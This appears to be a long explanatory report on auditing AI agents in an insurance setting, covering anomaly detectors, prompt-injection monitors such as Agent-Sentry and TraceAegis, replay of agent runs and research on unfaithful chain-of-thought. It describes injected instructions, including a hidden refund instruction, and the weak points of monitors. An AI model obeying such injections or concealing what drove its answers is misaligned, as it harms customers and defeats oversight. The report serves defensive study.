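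These percentages measure accuracy at finding whose mistake caused a failure, which is harder than finding who wrote a passage, as in the token results. The difference between over 80% and under 25% is therefore not a drop in token accuracy. The near-zero scores without the signal are unsurprising, because a record without names gives the model almost no way to identify anyone.

The method works only if every agent uses it from the start. The insurer couldn't apply it to last year's emails, or to text from a supplier whose software doesn't add the signal. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal. The team did not study agents that try to remove or forge it.

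Even perfect results would not establish compliance. The method might show that the claims agent wrote the email in e8, but R3 depends on whether the agent had read medical details and untrusted content, and R1 depends on what a person approved and when. *Auditable Agents* adds that the method can't reconstruct which agents communicated with each other. An auditor could use the result to choose whose stored records to look for first, but couldn't decide R1 or R3 until those records were found.

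## Finding anomalies in historical records

Anomaly detection can reveal problems that a compliance check would miss because no written rule covers them. Software learns from past records what an organisation's decisions normally look like, scores each case by how far it departs from that, and flags cases that score above a threshold. It also flags legitimate cases that happen to be rare.

### Counts, sequences and graphs

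The simplest detectors compare counts and rates. In the claims example, one account has received three payments within 20 days. If the insurer's records show that only 40 of 10,000 claimants' accounts received that many in any 20 days last year, the detector can base its score on the account being among the most unusual 0.4%. The comparison group matters because a garage that repairs cars for hundreds of customers would look extreme among claimants but ordinary among garages.

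A sequence detector learns which steps usually follow which. Suppose that after making a payment, the agent ended the run in 9,600 of 10,000 past cases, emailed the claimant in 390 and emailed a repair shop in 10. The email to the repair shop in e8 then has a probability of 0.001. A common anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the probability, which in base 2 is about 10 for this email and about 0.06 for ending the run. DeepLog and LogBERT use neural networks to find anomalies in system logs. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) points out that these two systems don't explicitly represent which events depended on which.

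Two runs can differ only in those dependencies. For example, the agent might email a shop at the address in the insurer's register in one run, and at an address from an invoice on an outside website in the other. The steps and their order are the same, so only a detector that uses the provenance graph can tell the runs apart.

### How one graph detector works

Researchers designed most graph detectors to find intruders using operating-system logs, with programs, files and network connections as the graph's nodes. *PIDSMaker* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) brings eight of these detectors into one framework and describes how each trains a model on normal activity, then scores new activity by how badly the model predicts or reconstructs it.

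Theseus, which Guerra and colleagues built as a reference model, does this as follows:

1. **Build the graphs.** It divides the log into 15-minute windows and makes a provenance graph for each.
2. **Turn text into numbers.** It splits program names, file paths and network addresses into parts. Word2Vec, a method that gives similar numbers to words found in similar contexts, converts each part. A weighted average of the parts describes the node.
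3. **Add the surroundings.** It averages the information from a node's direct neighbours and the links to them, then combines the result with the node's own numbers. This gives a list of numbers, z.
4. **Reconstruct the node.** A second neural network processes the nodes in the window together and tries to reproduce each z. Its attempt is called ẑ. Training on past activity makes these attempts more accurate for familiar patterns.
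5. **Score each program.** The score is s = ‖z − ẑ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.
6. **Compare the score with a threshold.** The threshold is the highest score of any normal program in a separate validation period.

Real lists are long, but this example uses only two numbers. If z is (0.9, 0.2) and its reconstruction ẑ is (0.8, 0.3), the score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If ẑ is (0.1, 0.7), the score is 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89. With a threshold of 0.5, only the second, poorer reconstruction would raise an alarm.

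An analyst still has to examine the graph to find the cause, because an odd name, odd neighbours or an odd combination of programs could each produce a score of 0.89. The insurer could try the same method with claims, approvals and payments as nodes, but results from operating-system logs would not show how well it works on the insurer's records.

### Agent-Sentry: learning from an agent's past runs

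Agent-Sentry applies the idea to AI agents and checks each action before it takes effect. It learns from labelled attacks as well as normal runs. The attacks are prompt injections, in which content that the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. Agent-Sentry has three layers:

1. **Structure.** A classifier examines 17 features of the action's provenance graph and history, such as which tools came before it and what share of its inputs came from untrusted sources. It estimates the probability that the action is malicious. Below 0.33, it allows the action. At 0.66 or above, it blocks it. Anything in between goes to the next layer.
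2. **Known values.** The software checks sensitive inputs, such as recipients and account numbers, against a list from past normal runs. It allows the action if the values are familiar and come from trusted sources.
3. **A language model's judgement.** A language model compares any remaining action with the user's request and decides whether to allow it.

The account number for the payment in e7 came from the customer record, so the classifier would probably allow the payment. The address for the email in e8 came from an outside website. If the classifier's result were uncertain and the address were new, the language model would have to decide whether anyone had asked the agent to email the shop.

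In one set of tests, the same person was a legitimate email recipient in some tasks and the attacker's chosen recipient in others. A list of permitted values would let the attack through if it included her address and block legitimate tasks if it didn't. Agent-Sentry can distinguish the cases because it also considers where the address came from and what the user requested.

Sequeira and colleagues tested two versions of the first layer. One uses XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the other combines 11 hand-written checks into rules. They ran the tests on AgentDojo (described earlier), AgentDyn (which has more open-ended tasks) and a larger benchmark of their own.

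| Training and test data | Decision trees: normal runs allowed / attacks blocked | Hand-written checks: normal runs allowed / attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Different parts of the team's benchmark | 96.4% / 96.8% | 89.3% / 95.3% |
| Trained on the team's benchmark, tested on AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 64.4% / 90.9% | 79.1% / 95.0% |
| Different parts of AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 69.1% / 91.2% | 87.1% / 93.2% |
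| The same AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs for both | Not tested | 95.1% / 94.3% |

The figures in the paper's abstract come from the last row. They measure how well the system fits runs it has already seen, which is a poor guide to how it handles new ones. The decision trees blocked more than a third of normal runs on unfamiliar tasks.

Sequeira and colleagues attribute much of this drop to how users phrase requests in AgentDojo and AgentDyn. A user might ask the agent to read a file and pay the bill, so a legitimate account number comes from the same kind of source as a malicious one. An insurer whose agent takes amounts from outside invoices would face the same problem.

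The language model made 3.1% of the decisions in the team's benchmark when the first layer used decision trees. When the model worked alone with a carefully tuned prompt, it allowed 98.0% of normal runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, about as good as the full system. With a plain prompt, those figures fell to 82.0% and 75.5%. The first two layers therefore make the result less dependent on one prompt. They also reduce the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

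The weakest point is that the first layer relies on the agent to report its own sources. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their search for copied values reduces this reliance but does not eliminate it, and they suggest using a separate model to track sources.

New kinds of behaviour are another difficulty. The paper says Agent-Sentry treats them as ambiguous and sends them to the language model. But the version with hand-written checks allows any action that matches none of its rules, so some new behaviour would never reach the language model.

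### Using the order and content of tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses gateway logs instead of the agent's own reports. These logs contain each tool's input and output and the order of the calls. The system learns only from normal runs. It first sorts tools into levels by their usual order, with interchangeable tools on the same level, and uses the levels to split runs into short units. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit normally occurs.

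One test of TraceAegis used an assistant that refers patients to hospital departments. The assistant normally records and analyses a patient's symptoms before making any referrals. It may refer a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress to orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. TraceAegis would flag a referral made before the assistant had recorded the symptoms. It would also flag a referral of someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even if the calls came in a familiar order.

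With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis found 96.3% of abnormal runs in the hospital test and 93.3% in a similar test on company purchasing. The same model without the learned patterns found 77.7% and 75.7%. In an exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis found 132 of 140 planted changes to the order of an agent's steps. That figure does not measure how often it would flag normal runs.

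*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) studied which information is most useful for finding attacks. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Zavrak measured performance mostly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

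Detectors that used tool names, response lengths and a code for each call's inputs reached an AUC of only about 0.64, and adding the structure of the calls did not help. Given the text of requests and responses, neural networks reached 0.89 to 0.92, and decision trees reached 0.975 without using any links between calls. An insurer that logs only tool names and message sizes to protect privacy should therefore expect much weaker detection.

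Provenance links may still be useful despite these results. Zavrak's software guessed the links by matching pieces of text, and the attacks mostly changed the content of calls rather than their pattern. Agent-Sentry gets more from structure because its features distinguish trusted from untrusted sources. The 0.975 may also be too high. All the attacked sessions came from one language model and the normal ones from eight, so the detector may have partly recognised that model's style. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUC was 0.784.

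| | Agent-Sentry | TraceAegis | Zavrak's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Normal runs and labelled attacks | Normal runs | Normal and attacked sessions |
| Main evidence | Source of each value | Order of calls and the conditions for them | Text of requests and responses |
| When it checks | Before each action | After the run | After the session |
| Main dependence | The agent's reports of its sources | Normal runs that cover the agent's work | Access to full text |

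### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary cases it flags. Its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. A low false-alarm rate does not guarantee high precision, because ordinary cases may vastly outnumber improper ones.

Suppose the insurer makes a million decisions, of which 100 are improper. A detector catches 90% of the improper ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

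| | Improper | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms flag improper decisions, so precision is 0.9%. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the insurer needs about 1,680 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work, to find those 90.

The general formula is:

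precision = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of decisions that are improper, d is the share of improper decisions that the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. Catching all 100 improper decisions would raise precision only to 1.0%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 ordinary decisions.

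The same detector would have 98.9% precision on a test set in which half the cases were improper. TraceAegis has 96.7% precision in the hospital test, but its published scores imply equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs and a false-alarm rate of about 3.3%. At that rate, the insurer's million decisions would produce about 33,000 false alarms, and precision would be about 0.3%. Agent-Sentry's best result on new runs has a similar problem, since it blocked 3.6% of normal ones.

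The insurer can improve precision by searching where improper decisions are more common. Suppose 20,000 of the million decisions are large payments to new accounts, and 50 of these are improper. The detector would raise about 245 alarms on these payments, 45 of them correct, for a precision of 18%. But the insurer would not be looking for the other 50 improper decisions.

The number of cases a detector misses is also hard to measure. A random sample of 1,000 decisions that raised no alarm would have about a 1% chance of including any of the ten missed cases. To estimate the detection rate, the insurer has to plant known test cases, though real wrongdoing may look different from the planted cases.

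### The highest score seen in validation

Many detectors set their threshold the same way as Theseus. The threshold is the highest score the trained model gives to any of a separate set of ordinary cases, called validation data. Any later case with a higher score raises an alarm.

If there are N validation cases, a new ordinary case scores higher than all of them with probability 1/(N + 1), assuming no two scores are equal and every order is equally likely. This is because each of the N + 1 scores has the same chance of being the highest.

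| Validation cases (N) | Chance of a false alarm per ordinary case | Expected false alarms in a million ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 999 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9,999 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The amount of validation data therefore sets the false-alarm rate, even if nobody intended it to. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) showed this with one intrusion detector in *Where the Numbers Come From*. When they used smaller samples of its validation data, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the model and the test scores stayed the same.

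The false-alarm rate of 1/(N + 1) is an average over all the validation sets the insurer might have drawn. The rate for any particular set may be higher or lower, and when N is large, it has about a 14% chance of being more than twice the average.

The calculation assumes that old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If the insurer validates its detector in summer and a winter storm brings hundreds of unusual claims, new scores will tend to be higher and the formula will underestimate the false alarms. Scoring accounts over a longer period can also break the assumption. If the detector scores each account by its most unusual day, an account has more chances to get a high score in a year than in a week, so a threshold based on one week of data would be too low for a year.

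The formula also gives no information about improper cases. A threshold that produces almost no false alarms may be so high that no improper case reaches it.

### How to judge a published score

ThreaTrace, a provenance-based intrusion detector, has a reported precision of 0.938 on one dataset. In their September 2026 audit, Moon and colleagues found that only seven of ThreaTrace's 994 alarms were for items on its own attack list. By the ordinary definition of precision, that is 7 / 994, or 0.007.

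The difference comes from the scoring rule. An attack item counts as found if the detector raised an alarm within two links of it, and the rule ignores false alarms within two links of an attack item. Under this rule, 12,847 attack items counted as found and 843 false alarms remained, so the score was 12,847 / 13,690 = 0.938. The number of attack items counted as found was almost 13 times the number of alarms.

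An alarm near an attack might still help an investigator, but closeness alone is weak evidence that it was useful. Moon and colleagues found that another detector's false alarms were often close to attack items, but so were comparable harmless items.

A detector's measured precision also depends on the list of attack items used to score it. The same alarms from MAGIC, another detector, had a precision of 0.944 with one list and below 0.001 with another. The audit does not determine which list is right. Anyone comparing two detectors should check that both were scored with the same list and the same way of counting.

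A team may also have used the test answers to choose which results to report. Training usually produces several saved versions of a model. The released code for Orthrus and Velox picks the version that does best on the test, which an insurer could not do because it would not know in advance which decisions were improper. Moon and colleagues instead used the final version and compared the detectors by attack detection precision. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds at least part of each attack with few false alarms. For Velox on one dataset, the score fell from 0.755 to 0.423. Across four comparisons, the average fell by 0.16 to 0.33, but the better detector on each dataset stayed the same.

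Scores also rise when the test repeats tasks from training. Using only tool names and message sizes, Zavrak's detector had an AUC of 0.898 when the team split sessions randomly between training and testing, but 0.640 when all the test tasks were new. The detector had apparently learned to recognise tasks that occurred more often in attacked sessions. An insurer should ask for results on claim types or periods that were not in the detector's training data.

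A summary score can also obscure how many items an analyst would have to review. In one of Moon and colleagues' tests, a model scored 0.501 for attack detection precision, but an analyst working down its list from the highest score would have had to review 6,754 items to find every attack. It would be more useful for an insurer to know how many alarms to expect each day and how many of the top 100 were correct.

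### When a list of known names does as well

Before buying a complex detector, an organisation can compare it with a simple one. In August 2026, Guerra and colleagues compared four learned detectors with a simple one that raised an alarm for any program missing from a list of every program name and path in the training data. The data came from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one team attacked another's computers.

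The comparison used F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. Recall is the share of attack programs that the detector found. The last column shows how many of the descriptive fields in each dataset, such as paths and command lines, contained data.

| Dataset | F1: list of known names | F1: best learned detector | Fields filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.007 | 24.0% |
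| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 | 42.4% |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.008 | 53.0% |
| Theia | 0.273 | 0.251 | 87.0% |

The list had the best F1 on all four datasets, but most of the scores were very low. On Cadets, its F1 of 0.021 and precision of 0.429 imply that it found only about 1% of the attack programs. Velox had a much higher precision there (0.883) but found even fewer. The list is also an incomplete defence because it never raises an alarm for a known program.

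Theia is the dataset where a richer model helped. Theseus ranked attack programs far better than the other learned detectors did, and 60.5% of its alarms were correct on average, compared with 17.7% for the list. Lowering its threshold to 60% of the original value raised its F1 from 0.251 to 0.623, well above the list's score. Guerra and colleagues found this threshold by trying several on the test data, so the higher score shows what the model could do with a setting that a user would not have known in advance.

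Theia also had the most complete descriptions. In FiveDirections, only 3.1% of programs had a recorded command line, so a complex model had little to learn from. Guerra and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute the improvement to the fuller records alone, because the datasets differ in other ways, such as their attacks and ordinary activity. Still, an insurer with sparse logs may gain more from recording better fields than from buying a better model.

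For the insurer, a comparable list might contain the repair shops it has dealt with before. The list would flag the email in e8 if the shop was new. A list of known bank accounts would be less useful, because every new customer would trigger an alert.

### Results from companies' own computers

DARPA's exercises are simpler than everyday work. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five intrusion detectors on data from two commercial security services that together cover more than 15,000 computers.

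Moving a detector to another computer often made it worse. On a Windows test machine, the average AUC was 0.867 when the training data came from the same machine, 0.599 when it came from a real user's computer, and 0.486, about as good as guessing, when it came from a Linux machine. But on the Linux machine, training on Windows data instead of Linux data raised the average from 0.506 to 0.642. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the models learned more about normal activity from the Windows data because it was more varied. A detector that the insurer trains on car claims may not work for home insurance, but more data from the right department won't always be better than varied data from elsewhere.

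The detectors also struggled with real attacks. In one case, where attackers had taken over cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency, four of the five detectors had an AUC below 0.65. The fifth, NodLink, reached 0.922 and found 86% of the malicious programs, but it raised almost 40,000 false alarms on one server.

Even correct alarms can create unnecessary work. In a related count for the mining attack, NodLink's 27,329 correct alarms came from 112 distinct things, because the same programs ran repeatedly. An insurer should group alarms about the same account or supplier so that an analyst doesn't investigate one problem hundreds of times.

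### When normal behaviour changes

The patterns in a detector's training data become outdated as an organisation's work changes, which researchers call drift. Xiao and colleagues trained the five detectors on one day's activity from a computer whose use changed constantly, then tested them on the following week. Although there was no attack that week, three of the detectors flagged more than 23% of the items they checked. Kairos stayed below 12% and Orthrus below 1%. Orthrus's rate was low because it raised very few alarms of any kind, and in an earlier test it had found only one of 44 malicious items.

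The false alarms had three main causes, each of which could also affect the insurer:

| Cause | Example from the study | Possible example in claims |
|---|---|---|
| Rare activity that was in the training data | A Windows program running over 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information | A legitimate claim for a racehorse |
| Activity that was not in the training data | A user downloading many images during an online meeting | The first claims under a new policy |
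| New names or details for familiar activity | Changed file names or network addresses | A repair shop with a new name |

Rare activity caused about half the false alarms from two of the detectors. More training data may not solve this, because such activity would still be rare in a larger dataset.

Xiao and colleagues reduced NodLink's false-alarm rate from about 25% to about 10% by grouping similar programs and treating frequent ones as harmless. An analyst who checked one program from each group would have about a third as many cases to examine. An insurer using this method could dismiss frequent wrongdoing along with frequent honest work, so it should check a few cases from each group before dismissing the rest.

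### When the history already contains wrongdoing

Drift is a reason to retrain a detector on recent data, but recent data may contain wrongdoing that nobody has found. If a claims handler has spent years approving inflated invoices from a friend's garage, the detector may learn that these approvals are normal.

Xiao and colleagues describe a real case in which an intruder had been stealing information since before anyone installed a detector. Four detectors had AUCs between 0.42 and 0.54, but NodLink reached 0.937 because the intruder's activity was a small share of the history and still looked unusual.

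Training on clean data from another machine did not reliably help, because that machine's normal activity was too different from the victim's. NodLink's AUC fell to 0.554. Three of the other detectors improved, but none exceeded 0.67.

Some published tests avoid this problem in a way that a real organisation cannot. MAGIC removes links to known attack items from the training history, which requires knowing which items belong to the attack. Guerra and colleagues left in programs that later took part in an attack, because a real user would not have known to remove them.

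A single improper case can be especially damaging in validation data because it can set the alarm threshold. If an undetected fraud scores 0.89 and that score becomes the threshold, a later fraud that scores 0.80 will raise no alarm. TraceAegis is also vulnerable because it never discards a learned relationship between tools, so later honest runs cannot remove a pattern that came from an improper run.

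The insurer can reduce these risks by first checking the history against its written rules and removing known violations. It can also have someone review the highest-scoring cases in the validation data before setting the threshold. When it retrains the detector, it should keep the old version for a while and look at cases that only the old version flags. Some will reflect legitimate changes, but others may be wrongdoing that has become common enough to look normal.

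### Unusual or wrong?

An anomaly score measures how unusual a case is, not whether it involves wrongdoing. The three payments in 20 days comply with R2, the payment limit, although they are unusual. But if the agent sent medical details to repair shops in every claim, each email would look normal even though it was wrong. Adversaries can also imitate normal activity, so a low score does not prove that a decision was proper.

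Written rules and anomaly detection therefore serve different purposes. The insurer can block a payment that breaks R1 because someone decided in advance that payments above €1,000 need approval. No rule forbids a payment just for being unusual, so an alarm is a reason to check the records but not to refuse the claim. Automatic delays would also be unfair to people with a rare illness or an unusual living arrangement, who may get high scores repeatedly.

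The insurer should record what each investigation found. Those outcomes show the detector's actual precision, and they may reveal a pattern clear enough to become a rule. For instance, if many confirmed cases involve a bank account changed shortly before payment, the insurer could require a second approval after any such change.

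## Reconstructing and explaining a single decision

An alarm, an audit or a complaint can each lead to an investigation of how one decision was made. Suppose the fraud model in the worked example returns 0.86 instead of 0.31. The insurer's software refuses every claim with a score of 0.80 or more, so it refuses this one with no person involved, and the claimant asks why.

An investigator can work through the case in five steps:

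1. Fix the question. "Why did you refuse my claim?" could mean "Did the software follow your rule?", "Was your data about me correct?" or "What would have had to be different for you to pay?" Each needs different evidence.
2. Extract the causal history. Ordinary code compared the score with the limit, so the refusal points back to the score and the rule. The score points to the claim and the customer record. The invoice is not in the history, even if the agent had already fetched it.
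3. Identify the versions in force at the time, including the fraud model, the limit and the customer record. If the insurer has since raised the limit to 0.90, today's rule would give the wrong answer.
4. Replay the steps with the recorded values. A score of 0.86 against a limit of 0.80 gives a refusal, so the software applied its rule correctly.
5. Change one input and see whether the outcome changes. The customer record says the policy began 30 days before the claim, but the claimant says it was 30 months. Given 30 months, the same version of the fraud model returns 0.42, and the insurer would have paid.

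If the claimant is right, a wrong date in the customer record caused the refusal. The last two steps are easy here because the supplier still has the old model and the rule is a simple comparison. They are much harder when a language model made the decision.

### Replaying recorded outputs

"Replay" can mean either rerunning the surrounding software with the stored outputs of the models and tools, or calling the models and tools again.

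When software replayed in Pollard's strict mode reaches a model or tool call, Pollard finds the recorded result, checks that nobody has altered it and returns it without making the call. If no recorded result matches, the replay stops. Syed and Silaghi report that no outside call got through in 155 tests, and that Pollard rejected all 60 stored results they had altered.

To find the right result, Pollard matches both the request and the chain of steps that led to it. The request alone is not enough because an agent might use the same words to ask for an account's payment count before and after a payment, and the correct answers would differ. In the same set of tests, a simpler store that matched only the request produced 930 unsafe matches.

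The software in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) can compare new events with recorded ones as it replays a run, and it stops at the first difference. An engineer who has changed the refusal code can use this to find where the new version first departs from the old one.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for this kind of replay to be reliable:

- The task, starting state, code and settings are the same as before.
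- Given the same state and inputs, the software between the calls always does the same thing.
- The log contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
- The replay checks the position and content of each request before returning a recorded result.

The model itself does not have to behave the same way twice, because nobody calls it again.

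The third condition can conflict with privacy. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that NovaFabric, his recorder for agent runs, cannot return a tool's result during replay if it kept only a hash of that result. The insurer would therefore need its separately stored copy of the customer record to replay e2.

A replay with stored outputs tests the insurer's own code, not the supplier's fraud model, so it would return 0.86 even if the model had malfunctioned that morning. Syed and Silaghi likewise say that strict replay cannot show that the original service was correct.

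### Running the model again

Calling the model again tests whether it would produce the same output, but several things can get in the way:

- Language models usually pick each word at random from a weighted list of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.
- The provider may have updated or withdrawn the model.
- Outside services, such as the repair shop's website, may give different answers.
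- The insurer may have deleted some of the data.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model should always pick the most likely word, does not fully solve the first problem. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, explains that the output of hosted models can still vary. Because computers round numbers as they calculate, the order of the calculations can affect the result, and that order can depend on how many requests the provider is processing together. Shah did get exact repeats from a model run locally, one request at a time, with a fixed random seed (the number that determines the random choices).

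Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls rerunning a hosted model a new experiment. The names of replay modes also need checking, as his own software shows. In September 2026, he described an "exact" mode that reran the model with the same weights, data and environment. In his October report on a later release, the "exact" mode reruns nothing and only checks whether the record has a fixed environment and a seed for every call.

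Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, measured how often agents repeat themselves across 2,957 runs of two invented financial tasks. One task was to investigate alerts about suspicious transactions, and the other was to deal with errors in financial data. The table shows the share of cases in which every run matched.

| Task and model | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same tools in the same order |
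|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Alerts, GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Alerts, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |

The same decision can therefore hide different behaviour. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 chose in all three runs to quarantine a record with a negative trade price. It also called a tool to escalate the problem to a person, but only in the first run.

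Some of the agreement may also come from the test software. If it could not find a valid decision in the model's answer, it filled in a default, which was "quarantine" for the data task. The logs do not show when this happened. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but it is still necessary to compare more than the final decision.

The rows with three runs and the rows with eight runs are not directly comparable, because full agreement is less likely with more runs. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three independent runs will all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), while eight will all agree only 43% of the time.

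Even perfect agreement is not evidence that a decision was right. Khatchadourian's follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), points out that an agent may repeat a decision because it overlooks the same fact every time.

An investigator who wants a particular result can also keep rerunning the model until the model produces it. The insurer should set the number of reruns in advance and log all of them.

### Changing one input

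If the fraud model always gives the same score for the same data, the investigator needs only one run per change. The results might look like this:

| Change to the recorded data | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | Refused |
| Policy began 30 months before the claim, not 30 days | 0.42 | Paid |
| Claim for €900, not €1,800 | 0.83 | Refused |

Changing one input at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a recent policy and a reported theft would each push the score above 0.80 on its own. If both are present, removing either one leaves the refusal in place, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The changes also have to be realistic. A policy that began 30 months ago for a car bought last week may be unlike anything in the fraud model's training data, so the model's score for it would mean little.

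Testing whether an input affected a language model's decision requires repeated runs, because the model's output can vary from run to run. Suppose the insurer lets its agent decide, and the agent refuses the claim in 18 of 20 runs with the recorded date and 5 of 20 with the corrected date. The 95% confidence intervals for the two refusal rates are about 70% to 97% and 11% to 47%. They don't overlap, so the date very probably affects the decision, although it does not determine the outcome of every run.

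Shah's tool applies this approach to individual steps. It can replace an action, a tool's result, part of the earlier conversation or the model itself, or it can let the model choose again. It then runs the rest of the task several times and compares the outcomes.

In Shah's main example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and sends a confirmation. The agent had already made its decision when it called the tool, so the tool call is not the step at fault. Using another language model to identify the faulty step from the log is unreliable. Shah cites a benchmark on which the best accuracy was about 14%.

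Rerunning a step also reruns every later step, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter simply because the agent gets another chance to make the real decision. Shah solves this by picking the latest step at which a rerun still clearly changes the outcome, after which the agent is committed.

Some failures need two errors. Suppose the agent refuses a valid claim only if it both misreads the policy date and skips a required check, and each error occurs in 30% of reruns. The chance of refusal then depends on which recorded errors the investigator keeps:

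| Errors kept from the original run | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| One | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Keeping the date error adds 21 percentage points if the check is run (from 9% to 30%), but 70 points if the check is still skipped (from 30% to 100%). The average of the two, 45.5 points, is the date error's Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit. The skipped check gets the same share, and together they account for the full 91-point increase. In an artificial run with this structure, Shah's tool estimated the shares at 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct 0.455.

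Shah tested the methods only on artificial cases with known answers. The tool also does not handle actions with real effects, so the insurer would have to replace its payment and email tools with simulations to prevent 20 reruns from sending 20 payments.

### Committing to a rule in advance

The claimant may accept that a score above 0.80 leads to refusal but suspect that the insurer chose this limit after seeing the claim, or uses another limit for other customers. Replaying one decision cannot settle this. Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose designing systems so that their operators can prove four things:

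- They used the same rule for every decision.
- They fixed and recorded the rule before they knew whom it would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controlled any random choice.

They call this procedural regularity. Publishing the source code would not establish that, because the code does not show whether the operator used it for a particular decision. Publication may also help people cheat, for instance by keeping each claim just below an amount that raises the score.

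Their approach combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. The insurer could use them as follows:

1. Before the year begins, it publishes a commitment to its rule, made with a hash and a random number like the earlier commitments to personal data. This fixes the rule without revealing it.
2. When a claim arrives, the insurer publishes a commitment to the data it will use.
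3. After the decision, it publishes a proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives that outcome.
4. The claimant checks the proof for their own claim, and a regulator checks that all the proofs refer to the same rule.

The claimant could then confirm, without learning the limit, that the insurer used the same one for everyone. Microsoft's talk abstract *Accountable Algorithms* says the method works even when all or part of the policy is secret. Another abstract, *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, says the commitments and proofs form an audit log whose integrity the public can verify.

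Random choices need special care because any selection is consistent with the rule. If the insurer sends 1% of claims for a full investigation at random, it could investigate a customer it dislikes and call the choice chance. It could also run the random selection thousands of times and keep the result it prefers. One remedy is for the insurer to commit to a secret number first, then make the selection using that number and a public one that nobody knew at the time, such as the result of a later lottery draw.

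The proofs show that the insurer applied its rule consistently, but not that the rule or the data was good. A wrong policy date, for example, would pass every check. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes rather than in the code. If past investigators concentrated on certain neighbourhoods, a fraud model trained on their findings may do the same, and the insurer could still prove that it applied the model consistently.

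A secret rule could also single out one person through a combination of postcode, sex and birth month. Finalizing the rule before claims arrive makes this harder, but an insurer already knows its customers, so a regulator should still inspect the rule.

Kroll and colleagues concede that their methods can be inefficient for some uses. Proving that 0.86 is above a limit is far easier than proving every calculation inside a large language model. The proof would also have to cover the fraud model, which requires the supplier's cooperation and a new commitment for each version.

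### Recorded steps and actual reasons

The log shows that the score was above the limit, which is a step in the process. Changing the policy date reveals a cause. Neither justifies treating new policies as suspicious. To justify that, the insurer would need evidence that new policies involve more fraud, and somebody willing to defend the rule.

When a language model makes the decision, the log may also contain its written reasoning, often called a chain of thought. This text may not describe what determined the answer, whereas a decision artifact records the options that the software compared.

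In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers tested whether a model's stated reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one answer, such as a remark that an expert favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Averaged across six types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

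Reasoning that leaves out a hint can still be accurate in other respects. The task also made omissions easy, because a model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, published later in 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes tests with hints too complex to use without written working. The models almost always revealed that they had used these hints. The agent's written calculation of a repair cost may therefore be better evidence than its one-line reason for distrusting a claimant.

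Two 2026 papers extend these questions to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Lie to Me* examines how faithful the models' reasoning is, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* looks at differences between the reasoning and the final answer. The insurer should store both the reasoning and the answer where the provider makes them available, since the answer may omit something the reasoning mentions.

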